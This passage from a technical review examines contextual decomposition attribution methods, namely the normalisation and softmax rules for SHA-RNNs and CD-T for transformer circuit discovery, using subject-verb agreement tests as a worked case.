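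The softmax rule has a related problem. Softmax gives equal, nonzero weights when all its inputs are zero, so a phrase that contributes nothing to the attention scores still gets a nonzero inside part. For example, if two earlier positions have scores of 2 and 0 that come entirely from other words, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119. The rule assigns 0.5 and 0.5 to the phrase, and 0.381 and −0.381 to everything else. The inside weights always add up to 1 and the outside weights to 0. A sigmoid gate also has a nonzero value at zero, but the published LSTM programs assign that constant to the intercept rather than to the phrase.

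### A small phrase with all the credit

The normalisation rule can attribute the whole output to a phrase that supplies only about 1% of the input. Let the phrase's part, β, be (0.01, −0.01) and the rest, γ, be (1, −1), with no learned scaling or constant. Their total, (1.01, −1.01), has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.01, so it normalises to (1, −1). β alone has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it also normalises to (1, −1), which leaves (0, 0) for everything else.

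Other rules divide the same output very differently:

| Rule | Phrase | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the phrase alone (2021) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Average over both orders | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Keep $s$ at 1.01, its value for the whole state | (0.01, −0.01) | (0.99, −0.99) |

The first rule is equivalent to using only the order in which the phrase comes first. Averaging over both orders halves the phrase's credit but still gives it far more than its share of the input. The third rule treats the standard deviation as a constant, which makes the operation easy to divide. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes several later methods that do the same.

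The direction of a tiny contribution can also affect the phrase's credit too much. If β is (−0.01, 0.01), the total is (0.99, −0.99), which again normalises to (1, −1). The 2021 rule now gives the phrase (−1, 1) and everything else (2, −2). Changing each element of the input by 0.02 has moved the phrase's credit from the whole output to minus the whole output.

The phrase's inside part has 650 elements, so it will rarely point in exactly the same direction as the whole state or exactly the opposite one. But without learned scaling, normalisation still gives it a standard deviation of 1, whatever its original size. Two words that supply 30% and 0.3% of a state would have equally large inside parts after normalisation.

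This exaggeration would not affect the subject attribution test if it happened only immediately before the logits. The 2021 rule and the constant-$s$ rule give inside parts that differ in size but point in the same direction, so both would favour the same verb form. The exaggeration can change the result only if the network later combines the inside part with others or passes it through more gates.

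The second block of the SHA-RNN makes this possible. Suppose its LSTM receives a normalised state at each word and adds these states together. Before normalisation, the first element of the inside part for "boys" is 0.50 at "boys" and −0.02 at each of "at", "the" and "car". Positive values of this element favour the plural, and the second element is always the negative of the first. If the whole state has a standard deviation of 1 throughout, the constant-$s$ rule gives a total of 0.44, which favours the plural. The 2021 rule turns the four values into 1, −1, −1 and −1, which add up to −2 and favour the singular.

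The failure in these examples follows from the printed rule, but Kersten and colleagues do not test whether it caused their results. Their program may also have worked differently from the printed rule, because they built it on the diagNNose library, whose documentation for *Decomposer* and related classes describes averaging over orders. That documentation is undated, so it may not describe the calculation the 2021 program used.

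### Correct verbs with misleading attributions

The NounPP results show how much predictions and attributions can differ. Each cell gives the percentage of correct verb forms, followed in brackets by the percentage of sentences that pass the subject attribution test.

| Condition | English SHA-RNN | English LSTM | Dutch SHA-RNN | Dutch LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.0 (92.3) | 78.3 (95.5) | 99.0 (83.3) | 94.7 (56.1) |
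| SP | 83.8 (93.5) | 54.8 (94.0) | 95.2 (82.0) | 94.7 (48.3) |
| PS | 82.5 (8.8) | 93.3 (54.6) | 91.5 (20.7) | 98.5 (70.0) |
| PP | 97.0 (9.0) | 96.8 (59.5) | 96.8 (21.3) | 98.7 (71.2) |

After a plural subject and a singular attractor (PS), the English SHA-RNN ranks the plural verb first in 82.5% of sentences, but the subject contributes more to the plural verb than to the singular verb in only 8.8%. In most of these sentences, according to the decomposition, a subject like "boys" contributes more to "greets" than to "greet", although the model correctly predicts "greet".

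The English LSTM shows the reverse on SP sentences. The singular subject favours the singular verb in 94.0% of them, but the model chooses that verb only 54.8% of the time. This mismatch is easier to explain, because the plural attractor could outweigh the subject. The English SHA-RNN's PS results can't be explained this way, because if "boys" favours the singular, no other word in "The boys at the car" is a likely source of the plural.

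Comparing SP with PP strengthens the point, because these conditions differ only in the subject's number. In the English SHA-RNN, changing a singular subject to a plural one reduces the share of singular predictions from 83.8% to 3.0%, so the subject's number strongly affects the verb. But the share of sentences in which the subject's contribution favours the singular verb falls only from 93.5% to 91.0%. The contribution may still shift towards the plural without crossing zero, which a pass-or-fail test would not detect.

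The pattern extends beyond NounPP. The next table averages the ten singular and ten plural conditions for each model, giving every condition equal weight.

| Model | Accuracy, singular subject | Accuracy, plural subject | Attribution, singular subject | Attribution, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English SHA-RNN | 85% | 92% | 95% | 9% |
| English LSTM | 73% | 93% | 93% | 58% |
| Dutch SHA-RNN | 88% | 95% | 72% | 46% |
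| Dutch LSTM | 94% | 95% | 72% | 72% |

The English SHA-RNN passes the attribution test in 52% of sentences overall, barely more than the 50% it would get if every subject's contribution favoured the singular verb. The most extreme result is for ThatNounPP sentences in which all three nouns are plural. The model predicts the right verb in 98.2% of these sentences, but the subject's contribution favours that verb in only 2.3%. The Dutch LSTM has no such asymmetry between singular and plural attributions.

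Kersten and colleagues say that the SHA-RNNs are consistently slightly less accurate than the LSTMs. The averages support this for Dutch, but in English the SHA-RNN is right 89% of the time and the LSTM 83%, even though the SHA-RNN has the worse attributions.

### A default or a fault in the method

Kersten and colleagues liken the low plural attributions to the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues reported, but argue that their own models' accuracy does not show a similar preference for the singular. They do not settle on a cause.

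Their statement that all the models perform well on both singular and plural subjects is too strong. The English LSTM scores 43.7% and 46.3% on two ThatNounPP conditions with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and 52.3% on plural NamePP sentences. The Dutch SHA-RNN scores 42.8% on SConj sentences like "The boys greet and the mother misses". But most of the weak results involve singular subjects, where the models wrongly predict the plural. All four models are also more accurate on average with plural subjects, so their predictions show no general preference for the singular.

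This does not rule out a singular default inside the networks, because the 2019 LSTM's overall predictions also showed no preference for the singular, even though its constants favored it. INTERCEPT* would measure such a preference, but Kersten and colleagues do not report it.

However, the attributions do not fit the 2019 default well. In the network that Jumelet and colleagues studied, plural subjects reliably favoured plural verbs, but in the English SHA-RNN they usually favour singular ones. A singular default explains why a singular verb might need little support from its subject, but not why a plural subject would count against the plural verb that the model predicts.

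The decomposition might produce this result by attributing singular information to the subject when it comes from the constants. The IN set allows some of this. But the normalisation rule assigns the constant $\delta$ to the part outside the focus, and diagNNose also assigns the intercepts there when the focus is a single word. If the 2021 program did the same, the constants had few direct ways to enter the subject's score.

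A fault in the new rules could explain why the SHA-RNN has lower plural attributions than the LSTM in both languages, since only the SHA-RNN uses layer normalisation and attention. But it can't explain why the English LSTM, which doesn't use the new rules, reaches only 54.6% on PS sentences, when the 2019 LSTM reached 100% with nearly the same architecture. That difference could come from training, the test words or the program.

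The subject's number might also act through gates or attention weights rather than as a signal. For example, "boys" could cause the network to let through plural content from elsewhere, which GCD would assign to the outside part. The low attribution would then be correct under GCD's definitions, but it would not measure how much the prediction depends on the subject.

### The claim of success

Kersten and colleagues write in their abstract that their experiments confirm contextual decomposition "can successfully be applied" to attention-based models. They show that the method can run on a network with attention and divide its logits into two parts, but not that those parts correctly measure the subject's influence. They introduced the attribution test to check whether explanations match human intuition, and by that standard the English SHA-RNN fails in all ten plural conditions.

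Their conclusion is more cautious than the abstract. They write that the attention models have more difficulty producing correct attributions for plural sentences, and they recommend a comparison with other attribution methods. This matters because the choice of method can determine whether the subject appears important. Arras and colleagues ran a related test on Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer, using sentences for which it had predicted the right verb form. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation placed the subject among the two most relevant tokens 88% of the time, compared with 28% for a gradient-based method and 24% for random scores.

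Recalculating the attributions with $s$ held constant would be a more direct check and need no new training. If plural subjects in the SHA-RNNs then favoured plural verbs, the normalisation rule would be the likely cause of the low scores. If they still favoured singular verbs, the next step would be to change the softmax rule, and then compare each SHA-RNN with a version trained without its attention head.

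## Adapting the decomposition to transformers

Kersten and colleagues recommended trying contextual decomposition on transformers, which rely more on attention than the SHA-RNN does. Jin and colleagues had already applied a version of it to BERT, and a later method, CD-T, works on both BERT and GPT-2. Each version needs a rule for how much of an attention weight to attribute to the phrase in focus, and the choice of rule can greatly change how much of the model's output is attributed to "boys".

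### What a transformer adds

Instead of a memory cell, a transformer has a residual stream, a list of numbers for each word position that it updates layer by layer. Each layer usually has several attention heads and a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. Gate factorisation can divide the feed-forward layer's activation function because that function, like tanh, acts on one number at a time.

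Residual connections are also easy to divide. They add each component's output to the stream instead of replacing it, so the inside and outside parts add separately. But the sum also preserves errors, so if one layer attributes too much to "boys", every later layer starts from an inflated inside part.

Normalisation is harder because it happens so often. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 25 normalisation steps, so the decomposition needs a rule that stays accurate when applied repeatedly. The rule for the SHA-RNN is a poor candidate because it can attribute a whole output to a tiny contribution.

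An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both can contain inside and outside parts. Suppose the query and key are single numbers. The query at "car" is 0.5 inside and 1 outside, and the key at "boys" is 2 inside and 0.5 outside. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. Of this, 1.0 comes from the phrase alone, 0.5 from other words alone, and 2.25 from products that mix the two. As with LSTM gates, the researcher has to choose which products count toward the phrase's contribution.

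An LSTM's sigmoid gates act on each element separately, but attention in a transformer uses softmax, so a higher score for "boys" lowers the weight of every other word. A phrase can therefore change the output by changing how much other words contribute, and the decomposition has to assign that effect either to the phrase or to the rest of the input.

The attention weight acts like a gate and the value vector like a signal, so GCD's rule for gates would multiply the phrase's part of each value vector by the whole attention weight.

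### Sampling contexts on BERT

Jin and colleagues avoided the hardest divisions. Their sampling method averages a phrase's effect over many replacement contexts and does not divide softmax. For phrases shorter than a threshold, it also applies the constant-$s$ rule from the SHA-RNN example, leaving the normaliser undivided on the assumption that a short phrase hardly affects it. The method divides the normaliser for longer phrases, which may change it noticeably.

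They tested the method on BERT models for two sentiment tasks, SST-2 and Yelp, and for TACRED, in which the model identifies the relation between two people, organisations or other entities in a sentence. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlate with the coefficients of a linear model or, for phrases, with human sentiment ratings.

| Method, on BERT | SST-2 words | SST-2 phrases | Yelp words | TACRED words |
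|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition (2018) | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Version by Singh and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sampling and decomposition | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Masking the phrase in one context | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Masking the phrase in sampled contexts | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Plain decomposition nearly fails on BERT, where its correlation on TACRED is 0.01, compared with 0.65 on an LSTM trained for the same task. The sampling method does far better, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from sampling, since Jin and colleagues report that not decomposing the normaliser also improved performance.

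The last row of the table weakens the case for decomposition. The method in that row replaces the phrase with padding, measures the change in the prediction and averages over sampled contexts, without dividing any internal state. It does better than the sampled decomposition on SST-2, about equally well on TACRED and slightly worse on Yelp. As in the LSTM tests, however, the reference scores for words favour methods that average out the effect of context.

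### How CD-T divides attention

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) introduced CD-T (contextual decomposition for transformers) in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*. The paper's title and attention rule later changed. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set out the newer rule in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*. Hsu and colleagues posted the first version on 1 July 2024 and the latest on 2 March 2025.

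The 2024 version uses the whole attention weight $w_j$ for both parts:

$$\beta^{out} = \sum_j w_j\,\beta^v_j \qquad \gamma^{out} = \sum_j w_j\,\gamma^v_j$$

This matches GCD's treatment of gates. Hsu and colleagues considered dividing the weights as well, but found that dividing only the values was easier to program and gave reliable results.

The 2025 version divides the weights after all. It proceeds in four steps:

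1. Multiply the inside and outside parts of the residual stream by the weight matrices for queries, keys and values. Split each intercept in proportion to the absolute size of the two results, as Singh and colleagues did for image networks.
2. Multiply the inside part of the query by the inside part of each key. This gives the inside score, and the other three products go outside.
3. Apply softmax to the inside scores alone. This gives the inside weights, and the outside weights are whatever remains of the true weights.
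4. Multiply the inside weights by the inside values and add the results. Everything else in the head's output goes outside.

In symbols, the inside part of the output is

$$\beta^s_j = \frac{\beta^q \cdot \beta^k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad \beta^w = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta^s) \qquad \beta^{out} = \sum_j \beta^w_j\,\beta^v_j$$

The output then passes through one more linear step, with the intercept split as before. The two parts always add up to the true output. Kersten and colleagues had used the same softmax rule for the SHA-RNN. Hsu and colleagues give no rule for layer normalisation. They refer to earlier work for other operations, but the 2018 LSTM equations contain no normalisation.

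The proportional rule for intercepts can attribute part of a default to the subject. If "boys" supplies half of a signal by absolute size, it also receives half of the intercept, including half of any push towards the singular that the intercept contains. GCD's interaction sets can keep the intercepts separate, but CD-T merges them into the two parts at every linear step.

### Equal credit for unequal weights

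The 2025 attention rule goes wrong when the querying position contains nothing from the phrase. That position's inside query is then zero, so all its inside scores are zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. This happens in the first layer whenever "boys" is the phrase in focus and "car" is the querying position, because the stream at "car" doesn't yet contain anything from "boys".

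Suppose the head sees three words with scores of 3, 1 and 0:

| Word | Score | Actual weight | Inside weight in CD-T (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Second | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

If the first word is in focus, the head copies 84% of that word's value vector, but the rule attributes 33% to it. If the third word is in focus, the rule attributes about eight times what the head copies. The rule can also reverse which word contributes more. If the third word's value vector is twice as large as the first's, the head copies ten times as much from the first word, but the rule attributes twice as much to the third.

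The credit also depends on sentence length. At the end of "The boys near the car", each of the five words gets an inside weight of 0.20, and at the end of a 20-word sentence each gets 0.05. The inside weights are the same whether a head attends almost entirely to "boys" or ignores it. In later layers, "car" contains some information from "boys", so the inside scores are no longer exactly zero, but small scores still give nearly equal weights.

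The rule also misses some of a word's influence through its key. The key for "boys" may contain a feature that matches the query from "car". The resulting score is a product of an inside key and an outside query, so the rule counts it as outside, even though the head attends to "boys" because of that word. The 2018 rule had the same problem with gates that other words open.

These results follow from the printed equations. The released program may treat softmax differently, and running the three-word example through it would show whether it does.

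### From words to attention heads

The 2024 version of CD-T still attributed predictions to words, using BERT models for film reviews and news topics. It identified phrases such as "a deep and meaningful film" as positive. Eleven graduate students ranked four explanation methods by how much each made them trust a prediction. CD-T had an average rank of 2.1, ahead of the common attribution methods LIME and SHAP and similar to or slightly better than integrated gradients. Such rankings measure only how plausible people find the explanations.

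The main purpose had already shifted to circuit discovery, the search for the network components that perform a particular task. In the example about "boys", the researcher would identify which attention heads carry the noun's number to the position before the verb, rather than measure how much the noun contributes.

This change requires a different starting point. An ordinary decomposition begins with the embeddings of the chosen words, whereas circuit discovery begins at the output of one attention head $s$:

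$$\beta_s = a_x(s) - \mu(s) \qquad \gamma_s = \mu(s)$$

Here $a_x(s)$ is the head's activation on input $x$, and $\mu(s)$ is its average over a chosen set of inputs. The inside part, β, is the difference between the two. If a head's activation is 5 after "boys" and its average is 3, then β is 2 and γ is 3. CD-T passes both parts forward through the network and measures how much of the inside part reaches the target.

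The search works backwards from the prediction. It first scores every head by its effect on the output and keeps the most relevant ones. These heads become the new targets, and the program scores earlier heads by their effect on them. It then removes heads that are not needed and stops when the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or no longer improves. When the target is a set of heads $T$ rather than the output, the relevance score is

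$$R(s,T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\lVert \beta_t \rVert_1}{\lVert \gamma_t \rVert_1}$$

The bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. One decomposition takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the model, and the program repeats it for every candidate head.

Tracing whole heads reduces the problem with equal weights, because a head writes to every position and the querying position therefore also contains some of the head's deviation. The problem returns when the researcher traces a head at a single position, a finer analysis that Hsu and colleagues present as an advantage of CD-T.

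One of their results shows that the ranking can still work despite this. In GPT-2 Small, they traced a head in layer 4 at one position to heads in layer 5 at a later position. By the printed equations, the later position's query contained nothing from the layer-4 head, so the inside weights should have been equal. The search still gave a high rank to a head that earlier researchers had identified by hand, which was possible because the inside values differ between heads even when the inside weights are the same.

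### Results on three tasks

Hsu and colleagues tested the 2025 version on tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by hand. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, the same model has to complete a range of years with a later year. In the docstring task, a transformer with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers has to predict the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

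They compared CD-T with two methods based on activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input and measures the effect on the prediction. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) makes these replacements systematically. EAP (Edge Attribution Patching) estimates their effects from gradients, which is much faster.

The main measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that a head from the manual circuit ranks above one outside it. CD-T averaged 97% and took seconds. EAP took about as long but did slightly worse on two of the tasks, while ACDC often took hours and did no better than the others. But CD-T's running time grows with the number of heads and positions. In the 2024 version, finding one level of a circuit in a BERT model for long pathology reports took almost two hours, about half as long as path patching, a related method.

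Agreement with the manual circuits is an imperfect standard, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, because a method can score lower for finding a head that the manual analysis missed. Their docstring circuit contains only five of the eight heads in the first manual circuit, but three of its other heads belong to an extended version that works better.

The second measure, faithfulness, compares the circuit's performance with the full model's:

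$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average score on the task, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model, and $\emptyset$ is the model with all attention heads ablated. As heads were added in order of importance, CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP on all three tasks. Hsu and colleagues left ACDC out of this comparison because of its runtime. The manual circuits still did better than circuits of the same size from either method.

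This test replaces the activity of every head outside the circuit and runs the model again, so it is an intervention, unlike the pruned predictions of 2019. But it checks only the choice of heads, not the size of the scores.

A circuit can also make many errors despite high faithfulness. On the docstring task, the full model scores 3.661, CD-T's circuit 3.235 and the fully ablated model −2.095, so the circuit's faithfulness is 93%. On examples that the full model always gets right, the circuit predicts the correct variable only 57% of the time, compared with 54% for the first manual circuit and 66% for the extended one.

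The greater-than figures appear to contain an error. The table gives a score of −2.095 for the fully ablated model, but the task's score is a difference between two sums of probabilities, so it cannot fall below −1. The printed scores of 0.761 for the circuit and 0.817 for the full model would give a faithfulness of 98% with that baseline, but 93% with a baseline of 0.

Hsu and colleagues also compared their circuits with random ones. The CD-T circuits used between 0.4% and 31.3% of the available heads or head positions, and they were more faithful at least 80% of the time, even against random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's heads. Hsu and colleagues describe the CD-T circuits as "80% more faithful", but the test measured how often they were more faithful, not by how much.

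### Choices that matter for agreement

The published circuits contain only attention heads. Leaving out feed-forward neurons would be a serious omission for verb number, because Yao and colleagues traced agreement in Pythia-1b mainly to those neurons. CD-T can in principle score them, but Hsu and colleagues leave that for later work.

The relevance score between heads has no sign, so a head that pushes towards "greets" after a plural subject can score as highly as one that pushes towards "greet". This helped on the indirect object task, where some heads work against the correct name and CD-T found them more easily than the other methods did. For a study of defaults, the direction matters most, and a researcher would have to recover it from the effect on the logits.

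Several steps also need tuning by hand. Hsu and colleagues vary how many top heads the search keeps at each stage, and divide each score by the average for its layer because the typical size of scores differs between layers. To address numerical instability, the program can also set one part to zero and the other to their sum when the inside and outside parts have opposite signs.

That adjustment could erase the evidence for a default. Suppose positive values of an element favour the plural. A plural subject contributes 3 and the network's constants contribute −2, so the element is 1. After the adjustment, the subject contributes 1 and the constants 0, or the subject 0 and the constants 1. Either way, the constants no longer favour the singular, and in the second case they appear to favour the plural.

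### Keeping the attention weights fixed

The unequal credit in the three-word example disappears if the attention weights are not decomposed, as in the 2024 version of CD-T. The first word is then credited with 84% of its value vector. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers also pass no relevance through softmax. Value zeroing sets a word's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how the result changes. In the example, it would remove the same 84%.

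A decomposition with fixed attention weights cannot explain why a head attends to "boys". If the noun's number also changes where heads attend, the noun's score omits that influence. Fixed weights also don't show what would happen if the first word no longer attracted attention. If its attention score fell from 3 to 0, the second word's weight would rise from 0.11 to 0.58, so the output would lose content from the first word and gain content from the second.

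*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes ACC++, a tracing method that addresses this competition by measuring effects on the true, nonlinear attention weight instead of on a linear substitute. The method traces a separate circuit for each prompt, and the paper applies it to the indirect object task in three language models.

For the question about verb number, it is better to start with fixed attention weights, because GCD treats gates the same way. A separate analysis of the attention scores could then test whether "boys" also causes the attention it receives.

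### Repeating the number and gender tests

At least one later paper, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), uses CD-T to find a circuit for a task in one language, then adapts that circuit to languages with little training data. It changes how CD-T obtains its average activations, because the original method estimates them from counterfactual examples, such as sentences with different names. Hsu and colleagues say that CD-T needs no hand-crafted examples, but all three of their evaluations used altered or impossible inputs of this kind from earlier studies.

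Neither version of CD-T includes a test of verb number or pronoun gender, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the 2019 tests with it. Subject-verb agreement is now a standard task for other circuit discovery methods. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to compare a new method with EAP and a variant, EAP-IG. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies it with ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG.

Anyone repeating the study would have to choose the average activation carefully, because β depends on it. For example, two imaginary networks could store number differently in one element of the state at the subject. One stores both numbers, as 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The other stores only the plural, as 2, and leaves the element at 0 otherwise. Words without number leave it at 0 in both networks. The table gives β for a plural subject and then for a singular one.

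| Source of the average | Network that stores both numbers | Network that stores only the plural |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of singular and plural subjects | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| 68% singular subjects, as in Wikipedia | 1.36 and −0.64 | 1.36 and −0.64 |
| Words without number | 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 |

With an equal mix of subjects, the two networks look the same, and singular and plural subjects contribute equally in both. Plural subjects seem to contribute about twice as much as singular ones with Wikipedia's mix, but only because they are rarer in the sample. Only the average over words without grammatical number distinguishes the networks. For pronouns, the average could be taken over neutral nouns such as "person" and "visitor".

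The outside part would then show what the model predicts without the subject's number, where a default should appear. The proportional rule would still move some of the intercepts' effect into the inside part, so repeating the 2019 tests would require tracking the intercepts separately, as GCD can.
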